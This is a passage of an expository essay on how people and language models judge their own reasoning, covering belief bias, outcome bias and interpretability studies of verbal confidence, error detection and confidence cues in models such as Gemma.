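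Some students thought aloud as they worked. They rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions 70 per cent of the time when they mentioned only the conclusion, compared with 30 per cent when they reasoned from the premises to the conclusion. Attending to the steps helped a lot but didn't remove the bias, because students who reasoned from the premises still accepted 54 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

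Evans and colleagues found little sign that some people are logical and others aren't. Each student in the third experiment judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 also accepted the second, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. The conflict between logic and belief seems to take place within each person.

### Poor reasoning or a lower standard

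Psychologists disagree about the stage at which belief affects reasoning. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two accounts of the interaction in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the *selective scrutiny* account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. On the *misinterpreted necessity* account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. For example, the premises of the invalid cigarette argument don't rule out its conclusion, and someone may think this leaves them free to go with what they believe. The thinking-aloud records give selective scrutiny only weak support. Students mentioned the conclusion first and then a premise in 31 per cent of the records for unbelievable conclusions and 27 per cent of those for believable ones, a difference far too small to explain the interaction.

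A rival view is that belief doesn't affect reasoning. People may be equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones whatever the conclusion, but need less evidence to call an argument valid when they already believe its conclusion. This *response bias* can by itself produce an interaction between validity and belief.

Suppose a reader's impression of an argument's validity can be measured on a scale. The impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for invalid arguments and 1 for valid ones. If the reader accepts unbelievable conclusions only when the impression is above 1, they will accept 50 per cent of the valid arguments and 16 per cent of the invalid ones. If they accept believable conclusions whenever it is above −1, they will accept 98 and 84 per cent. The gap between valid and invalid arguments is then 34 percentage points for unbelievable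 conclusions and 14 for believable ones, even though the reader's impressions distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.76. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, note that an analysis along these lines called every existing theory of belief bias into question.

Researchers can get round the reader's standard for calling an argument valid by showing two arguments and asking which one is valid. If both conclusions are equally believable, a general readiness to say "valid" doesn't favor either argument, and the share of correct choices estimates the AUROC directly. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports that belief bias disappeared when people could see both syllogisms at once. When they could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable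 conclusions more accurately than believable ones, as expected if belief affects the reasoning itself. *The neural correlates of belief bias* reports that research has consistently found a response bias, and that work from 2013 also found an effect on accuracy under some conditions, such as complex syllogisms, unlimited time or higher cognitive ability.

The dispute bears on whether people have a sense of how sound their reasoning was that is separate from their confidence in the answer. If believing a conclusion only lowers the standard for accepting an argument, the conclusion doesn't affect people's impression of the reasoning, and the bias enters when they use that impression to judge the argument. If belief changes the reasoning itself, the impression is already biased. The forced-choice results suggest that both can happen, depending on how easy it is to compare the arguments.

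### Outcome bias

A good decision can also turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

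The students saw both versions, some way apart, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, which should have reduced the difference between the ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one version. Ratings averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure.

People judged simple gambles in a similar way. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. The gamble's outcome influenced their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

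Most of the participants Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision. In the first experiment, seven of the eight students they asked said so, but those seven still rated decisions higher after good outcomes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four showed the same bias.

However, most participants in the large replication thought they *should* take the outcome into account, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people clearly said no, and they showed a bias too (1.71 against 0.96). Some participants may have taken a "correct" decision to mean one that turned out well, in which case their ratings don't measure their view of the thinking behind it.

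### When an outcome is evidence about the process

People who judge decisions by results have a good defence. Sound processes usually produce better results, so a result is evidence about the process. For the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, someone who learned only that an answer was right could justifiably raise their estimate of the chance that the work was error-free from 55 per cent to 84 per cent.

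Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. If all we know is that a space shuttle was lost, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. They argue that the outcome is useful because it is evidence about things the decision-maker knew and we don't. Once we know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, the outcome is no longer evidence of how good the decision was.

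Bayes' rule shows why. A death should change the odds that the decision was good by this factor:

P(death | good decision) ÷ P(death | bad decision)

If we don't know the risks, a death is more likely after a bad decision, because bad decisions include operating on patients who are unlikely to survive. The factor is then below 1, and we should think less of the decision. But if we know that the risk was 8 per cent and that the physician had no other information, the factor is 0.08 ÷ 0.08 = 1, so the death should not change our view of whether it was wise to operate at that risk.

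Participants may have suspected that they hadn't been told everything, for example that the patient looked unusually frail and a competent physician would have noticed. That suspicion could explain why the outcome mattered more in the replication when the physician decided (a difference of 1.36) than when the patient did (0.86). It can't easily explain the bias in judging gambles, where the experimenters told people that a fair roulette wheel settled the result and that the gambler knew nothing more than they did.

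In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students' ratings were even harder to defend, because a proper use of the outcome would have pushed them the other way. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing which decks to draw cards from for both of them, and that each red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other's composition was unknown. The classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was sensible if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because the unknown deck was then probably more than half red. So a classmate who lost both times had decided better than one who won both times. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

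### Judging one's own argument in disguise

People who produce an argument already agree with its conclusion, so belief bias should make them lenient about their own reasoning. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked 237 people online to choose an answer to each of five short reasoning problems and explain their choice. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds.

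On one problem, the "other person's" answer and argument were the participant's own. The experimenters told participants who had answered wrongly that they had originally given the right answer, and told those who had answered correctly that they had originally given the most common wrong one. When the experimenters later revealed the trick, 53 per cent of participants said they had noticed it, and the experimenters excluded them from the main analysis.

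Those who hadn't noticed rejected their own argument 56 per cent of the time. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for invalid answers and 41 per cent of those for valid ones. In a second experiment, the figures were 69 and 43 per cent. When the same people had first had to justify their quick, intuitive answers in that experiment, they abandoned 24 per cent of the valid ones and 20 per cent of the invalid ones, so writing an argument didn't help them find their mistakes.

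Participants chose between two answers and never rated the arguments, so the results don't establish that people can see flaws in their reasoning once they stop thinking of it as theirs. Whenever a participant's own argument was for an invalid answer, the valid answer was also on the screen, labelled as theirs. Some may have recognised the better answer without finding anything wrong with the argument. Excluding participants who noticed the trick may also have skewed the results, because people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice it (64 per cent against 41 per cent in the first experiment). If those who noticed had the clearest arguments, the figures overstate how often people reject good reasoning of their own.

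Trouche and colleagues found that people rejected about four in ten of their own valid arguments a few minutes after writing them. They compare this to belief bias, in which people examine an argument more strictly when they disagree with its conclusion. People who examine arguments more strictly catch more bad ones but also reject some good ones.

### Having considered the tempting answer

Confidence can also rest on how a person reached the answer. Most people who solve the bat-and-ball problem presumably think of 10 cents first, see that it fails, and move on to 5 cents. They know they ruled out the obvious alternative, which gives them a reason for confidence that people who stop at 10 cents don't have.

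Mata, Ferreira and Sherman, in *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, gave 75 students three puzzles of this kind and asked how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9. Students who solved all three averaged 8.70, and those who fell for the tempting answer every time averaged 7.30. The gap also appeared within individual students. Those who solved some puzzles and fell for others averaged 8.30 on the ones they solved and 7.07 on the rest.

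The students also guessed what most other people had answered. Everyone who had given the tempting answers thought that others had too. Most of those who had solved the puzzles also thought that others had given the tempting answers, which suggests that they knew what those answers were. In a later study, Mata and colleagues showed people the answers they hadn't given. People who had solved all three puzzles were just as confident after seeing the tempting answers (8.00 before and after), as we would expect if they had already considered and rejected them. After seeing the correct solutions, people who had missed all three sharply lowered their estimate of how well others do.

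This is suggestive, but Mata and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether awareness of both answers caused the extra confidence. In a study with a reworded bat-and-ball problem, 64 per cent of those who were right from the start said the tempting answer had crossed their minds, and the rest did not. The lower confidence in wrong answers could also be the error sensitivity that Beucler and colleagues describe.

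In the bat-and-ball problem, the same easy addition that rules out 10 cents also shows that 5 cents is right. Someone who checks both answers has reasoned better and also tested their answer better, so either could explain their extra confidence. Syllogisms offer no such quick test, and with them it was less clear that people who answered correctly were more confident. In a study of 74 students, those who got all four belief-bias problems right (6.81) were more confident than everyone else combined, but not reliably more confident than those who got all four wrong (5.82).

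### Whether people keep the two judgments apart

People's judgments of reasoning do depend partly on the reasoning itself. In all of the experiments by Evans and colleagues, the acceptance rate for arguments with unbelievable conclusions was 38 to 49 points higher when the argument was valid than when it was invalid. Students accepted roughly half of the valid arguments for claims such as "some cigarettes are not addictive". They presumably still disbelieved those claims, so they seem to have judged the reasoning good and the answer wrong.

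But changing only the result also changes how people judge the process, even when they can see the whole process and believe the result shouldn't count. Their judgment of the process depends partly on the process itself and partly on the result. This falls short of what Sternberg's test requires, which is evidence that each judgment can change without the other.

These experiments couldn't have met that standard, because each asked its participants for only one of the two judgments. Evans and colleagues asked participants whether the conclusion followed, and had other people rate how believable it was. A better test would ask the same person whether the argument is valid and whether its conclusion is true. Most people know that some addictive things are not cigarettes, so replacing a valid argument for that claim with an invalid one should barely change their confidence in it. If their confidence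 fell along with their opinion of the argument, then their judgment of the argument would be influencing their belief in the conclusion, as well as the other way around.

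## How a language model forms confidence in its answer

In Koriat's account of the Sydney question, a person's confidence in an answer comes from the same considerations that led them to choose it. Someone who chose Sydney can be more or less sure of it, but can't conclude that Canberra is the better answer, because most of their considerations favoured Sydney. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call such models *first-order*. In a *second-order* model, confidence depends partly on evidence that didn't drive the choice. Recent experiments suggest that language models are closer to second-order, at least when they answer short factual questions.

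### One signal or two

In Fleming and Daw's example, a person judges whether something on a screen is moving left or right. The true direction is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person's evidence, X_act, is the true direction plus random noise, and they answer "right" if X_act is above 0 and "left" otherwise.

In the first-order model, confidence comes from the same number. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally likely, the probability that the answer is right is

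1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2|X_act|))

Someone whose evidence (X_act) is 0.05 answers "right" with 52 per cent confidence, and someone whose evidence is 1 does so with 88 per cent. Confidence never falls below 50 per cent, because anyone whose evidence favours left would answer "left".

In the second-order model, confidence is based on another quantity, X_conf, which is usually correlated with X_act but not identical to it. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging somebody else's decision. Suppose two people watch the same screen, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The first answers "right". The second has an X_conf of −1.5, which favours left by 20 to 1. But the first person is correct 84 per cent of the time, so their answer is itself evidence for right, by about 5 to 1. Together, these make the odds nearly 4 to 1 that the answer is wrong, so the second person's confidence in it should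 be 21 per cent. Someone who judges their own decisions in this way can answer "right" and then conclude that they made a mistake.

Second-order models can detect their own errors only to the extent that X_act and X_conf differ. If the two are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the second-order model becomes the first-order one. Detecting errors doesn't strictly require a full second-order model, but it does require some evidence that the choice didn't use. Fleming and Daw also describe a *postdecisional* model, in which a person keeps gathering evidence after answering, adds it to what they had, and so can also change their mind.

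For a language model, the natural first-order signal is the token log-probability. If the model always picks the most probable token, no alternative scored higher. But the most probable answer to an open question may have a probability of only 30 per cent, so a first-order model could correctly report that its answer is probably wrong, even though it couldn't prefer a different one. A model that rejects its own answer therefore isn't necessarily second-order. To establish that it is, researchers also have to show that its assessment draws on information the token probabilities lack.

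### Where a confidence rating comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces the origin of verbal confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Each prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, the short answer the model had given earlier, a line break, an instruction to choose one of ten confidence classes, and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The model gave its rating immediately after the colon. It had answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

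The model might work out its confidence only at the colon, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later. The hidden state at the line break can distinguish these possibilities. It can't reflect the request for a rating, because the request comes after the line break and a hidden state never draws on later tokens. If that state already determines the rating, the model assessed the answer without being asked to.

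Kumaran and colleagues first tried *steering*, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. They took the average state for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average state for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting vector captured a difference in confidence, not correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but mainly at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

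They then used activation patching. When they replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none.

These results don't rule out that the line break holds only a copy of the answer, which the model later uses to compute its confidence. To test this, the researchers copied the state at the line break from one question into another of similar length. States from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of confident answers, and states from high-confidence questions raised the ratings of doubtful ones. These shifts were much larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, which controlled for the disruption that any copied state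 might cause. The question and answer in the prompt never changed, so the copied state must have carried information about confidence itself.

In the last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues traced how confidence information reaches the model's rating. A model uses a mechanism called *attention* to draw on earlier tokens, and researchers can block it between chosen tokens. When they blocked attention from the final colon to the question and answer, about 10 per cent of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21 per cent of ratings. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20 per cent, and the effect came about 6 to 8 layers earlier. Confidence information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to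 the rating.

The information behind the rating doesn't all pass directly from the line break to the colon. In the longer prompt, cutting that direct link had no effect, presumably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Hiding the last token of the answer from everything after it changed half of the ratings. When only the line break had access to that token, 20 per cent changed, so the state at the line break carries much, but not all, of what the rating depends on.

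Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model computes confidence automatically as it answers. But in these experiments, the model was reading back an answer from an earlier run. They argue that this doesn't matter, because the same preceding text always produces the same hidden states. The text wasn't quite the same, though, because the new prompt began with a notice that a question and a previous answer would follow. The evidence is therefore most direct for a model reading an answer, and slightly less direct for one writing it.

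### More than token probabilities

The model would be first-order if its confidence rating reflected only how probable the answer's tokens had been. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these measures explained 10 per cent of the variation in verbal confidence, and a linear probe on the model's state at the line break explained a further 38 per cent.

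The comparison favours the probe, which could use thousands of numbers that might reflect the topic or difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the answer. The extra 38 per cent shows that the rating isn't a readout of token probabilities, but it doesn't show what else the rating depends on. Despite the extra information, the rating separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than the average log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

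A null result supports the same conclusion more directly. The hidden state just before the answer produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, so if the rating were a readout of those probabilities, interfering with this state should change the rating. Steering, patching and averaging out the state did not change it, although the same interventions did at the line break. A probe of the state just before the answer still accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the later rating, compared with about 75 per cent for a probe with the same settings at the line break. So the model apparently has some evidence from the moment of choice but makes little direct use of it when rating the answer. The choice can still affect the rating indirectly, because it determines which answer is rated.

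*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the difference between the scores of the possible answers and the model's verbal confidence belong to different stages and don't compete. On this view, the score difference expresses confidence in the decision, and verbal confidence may add a second evaluation.

### Detecting and correcting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second evaluation helps a model find its mistakes, using 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma first gave a short answer and a confidence rating. In a new prompt containing that answer, it marked the answer as correct or incorrect with a single Y or N. Given this verdict, it then answered the question again.

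The standard measure of performance on the second task is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between the model's impressions of right and wrong answers. The invented reader of arguments in the last section had a d′ of 1, and Gemma's was higher, at 1.67. Yet Gemma accepted 68 per cent of its wrong answers, along with 98 per cent of its right ones. It had information about its errors but answered "N" only when the evidence of an error was strong.

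Roughly five out of six answers that the model rejected were wrong, so a rejection was informative. An acceptance was much less informative, since about 19 per cent of accepted answers were wrong, compared with about 24 per cent of all answers. The model's overall accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent on the first attempt to 79.2 per cent on the second.

The verdicts depended on more than token probabilities. Among the wrong answers, log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), but the model's earlier confidence rating predicted this fairly well (0.737). Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on the state at the line break before the instruction to verify. They compared the probes with the best combination of behavioural measures, such as log-probability, verbal confidence and, for the last two rows below, how strongly the model preferred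 Y to N.

| Outcome to predict | Number of answers | AUROC, behavioural measures | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model accepts its answer | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The model's verdict is therefore nearly settled by the time it reaches the line break. The last row shows the weakest result. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and nothing in the model's behaviour indicated when. The probe did better than chance, but it would rank a successful correction above a failed one only 61 times in 100. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, a probe would do so 67.9 times in 100, compared with 57.5 for the behavioural measures.

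The probe might just detect how well the model knows the subject. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that knowledge separately, by asking each question 20 more times and counting the right answers, and the probe still added information after they controlled for it. They also point out that the direction in hidden-state space that predicts the verdict is almost perpendicular to the one that predicts this knowledge (a cosine similarity of 0.007). That argument is less convincing, because directions that look unrelated can carry much the same information. A probe they trained on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, pointed in a direction only slightly similar to the trivia probe's (0.132), yet it predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934.

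Patching showed that the state at the line break is sufficient for much of the model's ability to detect errors, but it isn't necessary, because the end of the answer carries overlapping information. In a set of 1,000 questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages cut d′, a measure of this ability, from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break's state brought it back to 0.89. Averaging out that state alone did no harm, but when the last token of the answer was also disrupted, averaging it out lowered d′ from 0.82 to 0.31 at layer 27.

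Kumaran and colleagues compare this process to human memory. Someone may fail to recall a name but recognise at once that a suggested name is wrong. In their analogy, producing an answer is like recall, and then evaluating whether the finished answer fits the question is like recognition.

### When the model reasons first

Most of this evidence comes from answers of a few words, written without any reasoning, by models of 7 to 27 billion parameters whose hidden states researchers can inspect. Similar effects appeared in the first study with school-type multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, but Gemma didn't write out its reasoning there either.

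The exception is a replication with Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that reasons in writing before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave it trivia questions, then showed it each question with its reasoning trace and answer and asked for a confidence rating. Patching and swapping the state at the line break again changed the model's confidence, but averaging out that state did not. Losing the information at the line break may not matter because the model also has it elsewhere. Using probes, the researchers found that information about the coming rating built up over the trace and was about as strong at the trace's last token as at the line break.

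This extends the finding about where models store confidence, but it is a weak test of whether that confidence reflects the quality of the reasoning, because trivia questions rarely need reasoning. In the published example, the question asks for the name of a hare's nest, and the trace describes the nest before giving the word "form". Information about confidence could build up over such a trace because the answer gradually becomes clear, whether or not the model represents how good the reasoning is. Magistral also rated about 92 per cent of its answers "Almost certain", which left few doubtful cases to study, and the researchers did not compare good and bad traces that led to the same answer.

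Models can fail to notice a bad step even when asked about their reasoning. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models reported, as they worked, how confident they were of being on track. Their average confidence was between 95 and 100 per cent just before an error, at the error and just after it. The study didn't test whether the same models would spot the error if they read the steps in a fresh prompt.

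### What the second signal evaluates

The state at the line break predicts the model's own verdict much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In the trivia data, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model preferred Y to N, but at only 0.46 with correctness.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, four of which reason before answering. Each model answered a question, rated its confidence, and later had to choose between showing its answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the model's internal state just after the answer predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.94 and correctness with about 0.66.

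Ratings can predict a model's choices better than they predict correctness and still measure the chance of being right. If a model withheld every answer it rated below some level, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, even if they were honest estimates of that chance. They would predict correctness less well, because correctness also depends on facts the model doesn't have. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that log-probability could account for. In the four models that don't reason before answering, what remained still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This suggests that the second signal reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer more than further evidence that the answer is true. This interpretation depends on log-probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about correctness. They seem to in those four models,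 but in the reasoning models the ratings often predicted correctness better.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, reached a similar conclusion from cases where models misjudged their own answers. Lu trained probes to score right answers above wrong ones, either in mathematics or in questions about film actors, and tested each on the other subject. When right answers that the model later rejected were compared with wrong answers that it later accepted, the probes tended to score the wrong ones higher. This happened in all four models, whichever subject the probes were trained on. The result shows that a probe trained on correctness can mostly pick up whether the model endorses an answer. It doesn't show how common such misjudgements are, because Lu chose questions that each model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only firm judgements.

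The stated rating can also be more favourable than the stored evaluation. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters and found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raise the rating at the last token before the model states it. Steering those components in one of the models reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11. Lowering every rating could have a similar effect, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

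There is good evidence that some language models evaluate an answer using a second signal in addition to the probabilities that produced it. Both signals concern the result. The clearest evidence for this is an experiment in which Gemma judged answers it hadn't produced. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions, and presented them to Gemma as a candidate's. Gemma accepted 31 per cent of the plausible answers, 11 per cent of the clearly wrong ones and 2 per cent of those from an unrelated subject. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts on the clearly wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.84. Gemma had no process of its own to assess, and the prompt didn't say how the candidate had reached the answer, so Gemma could only have evaluated how well the answer fitted the question.

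The researchers chose factual questions partly because the model has no written reasoning to recheck, so if it corrects itself, it must be using its knowledge differently. This strengthens the case for a second signal, but the experiments therefore can't show whether that signal responds to the quality of reasoning. It might, since a model's readiness to stand by an answer could depend on many things, including whether it noticed a flaw in its working.

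A signal based only on how well the answer fits the question would be the same whether a model multiplied the sides of the square room or added them up, since the answer is 16 either way. The signal would have to differ between the two methods to count as process confidence.

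## Cues that shift a language model's confidence

Kumaran and colleagues traced where Gemma's confidence rating forms, but the rating must also depend on something about the question, the answer or the reasoning. Researchers have tested several possible cues, including how consistently a model gives the same answer, how much it writes before answering and which words it uses. Some of these predict accuracy but may not affect the model's confidence, while others correlate with confidence but have little to do with accuracy.

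### Output consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, calculated output consistency, a model's tendency to repeat the same answer, for multiple-choice questions as

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely (H = log M) and 1 when one option has all the probability (H = 0). The model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option.

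Yax and colleagues tested ten small open models on science, medicine and arithmetic questions, which the models answered without writing any reasoning. Each model first gave a percentage estimate of its chance of answering a question correctly. These estimates barely correlated with accuracy (0.04 on average). The researchers then fine-tuned each model, together with a linear probe on its final hidden state, to predict its accuracy on each question. On question categories outside the training data, the correlation between these predictions and accuracy averaged 0.73.

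Training may not account for all of that rise, because the first figure comes from a number the model wrote and the second from a probe. The prompts were also plain text rather than the conversational format chat models normally receive, which may have lowered the first figure.

Although the researchers trained the models to predict accuracy, the predictions often followed consistency more closely. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on medical questions, for example, had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option and so had an accuracy close to zero. Its confidence never fell below 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

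For example, suppose a model puts 97 per cent of its probability on one of four options and 1 per cent on each of the others. With natural logarithms, H is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 0.88, whichever option has the 97 per cent. If a network can detect only consistency, its best prediction is the average accuracy of all training questions with the same consistency. Suppose the favoured option is right on 85 per cent of those questions. That average is then 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.83.

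| The model's probabilities | Consistency | Accuracy | Best prediction from consistency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25% on each option | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model would be 83 per cent confident on a question it gets wrong 99 times in 100. Its confidence would also never fall below about 25 per cent, because that is its accuracy when it has no preference.

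Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with Qwen3.5-9B's confidence having a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, since they asked for multiplication by a one-digit number and training included multiplication by longer numbers. The medical test topics, such as ophthalmology, were less like anything in training. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. In general, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

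Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how well it does on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could, but that this knowledge doesn't carry over to other subjects. A model can use how consistently it gives the same answer as a guide on any subject, but an imperfect one, because it can absorb a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. It still did so when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, far from the output probabilities, but most of the ability to follow accuracy disappeared there.

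This explanation of the arithmetic results seems incomplete. A model that based its predictions only on its general skill at multiplication would make similar predictions for all questions of the same size, which could hardly produce a correlation of 0.99. The network must have used information about individual questions. Perhaps training on 108,000 arithmetic questions enabled it to find right answers that the original model missed.

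People are similarly most confident in popular answers, including popular wrong ones such as Sydney, according to the consensuality principle. But their confidence also depends on which answer they choose. In Koriat's model, the few people who choose Canberra tend to be less sure than the many who choose Sydney. The trained models produced one number per question before answering, so a model's confidence would be the same whether it then gave its usual answer or a rare one. Yax and colleagues also compare their result with a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in what they had perceived followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. In that study, however, consistency meant the chance of giving the same answer again. In the example above, that chance is 0.97 for the favoured option and 0.01 for any other, whereas the entropy formula gives 0.88 for the question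 as a whole.

### Trace length

An observer can also look at how much a model writes as it reasons. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested whether shorter reasoning traces are more likely to end in right answers. They compared six reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from. Developers had trained the reasoning models by fine-tuning on long worked solutions, by reinforcement learning, or both.

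Across ten sets of questions, the length of a reasoning model's trace separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its stated confidence did. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of trace length averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.81, with the highest value on trivia. Length predicted correctness much less well in the original models. Harder questions need longer traces, but length still had some predictive value among questions that GPT-4o rated equally difficult.

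The training method could have produced this pattern by accident. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, divides the reward or penalty for a response by its length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.002 per token over 500 tokens but 0.0005 over 2,000, which encourages long wrong answers. Devic and colleagues therefore trained a model with 7 billion parameters with a version of GRPO without this division. The average AUROC of trace length still rose, from 0.56 to 0.59. It rose from 0.54 to 0.68 on trivia but fell on two of the ten sets. The accidental incentive can't be the whole explanation, though the effect of training was modest in this experiment.

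Devic and colleagues think that trace length is a useful confidence signal largely because long traces contain more *forking tokens*. These are words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token probabilities tend to be widely spread, so the text could easily have gone another way. Counting how often the 50 most uncertain tokens appeared in OpenThinker2's traces gave an average AUROC of 0.74, slightly better than length. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.72, but the researchers chose the best word for each set of questions after seeing the results.

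Trace length, like the response times that psychologists measure, tends to be low when a problem is easy. But a model may settle on an answer early and then check it at length, so a trace can contain both the first answer and the rethinking, which the two-response procedure times separately. Trace length may therefore be closer to rethinking time than to answer fluency. A few hundred steps of training can also change how trace length relates to correctness, so the relationship found in one model may not hold in another.

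It isn't clear whether the models themselves use trace length as a cue. Among the larger reasoning models, combining trace length with stated confidence gave a better score than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons, so their stated confidence doesn't use all the information in trace length. Length is a feature of the reasoning and may be a cue for judging it, but Devic and colleagues compared length only with whether the final answer was right. A trace can be long because the model checked every step or because it repeated itself without making progress, and these should have opposite effects on confidence in the reasoning.

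### Wording

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in a reasoning trace that predict the model's confidence. They gave seven models 21,500 multiple-choice questions and added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. They then predicted confidence from how often each phrase of one to five words appeared, and ran a separate analysis to predict whether the answer was right.

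In a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen, confidence was higher after traces containing "options hmm" or "answer wait let" (presumably from text such as "the answer. Wait, let me") and lower after "really stuck". The phrases that best predicted this model's confidence all had zero weight in the analysis of accuracy. This is compatible with the success of counting "maybe", because Ozaki and colleagues adjusted their counts so that long traces wouldn't dominate, which removes much of what makes a simple count informative. Their results for individual words also need care, because their text lists "perhaps" among the words that raise confidence, but it has one of the largest negative weights in their table.

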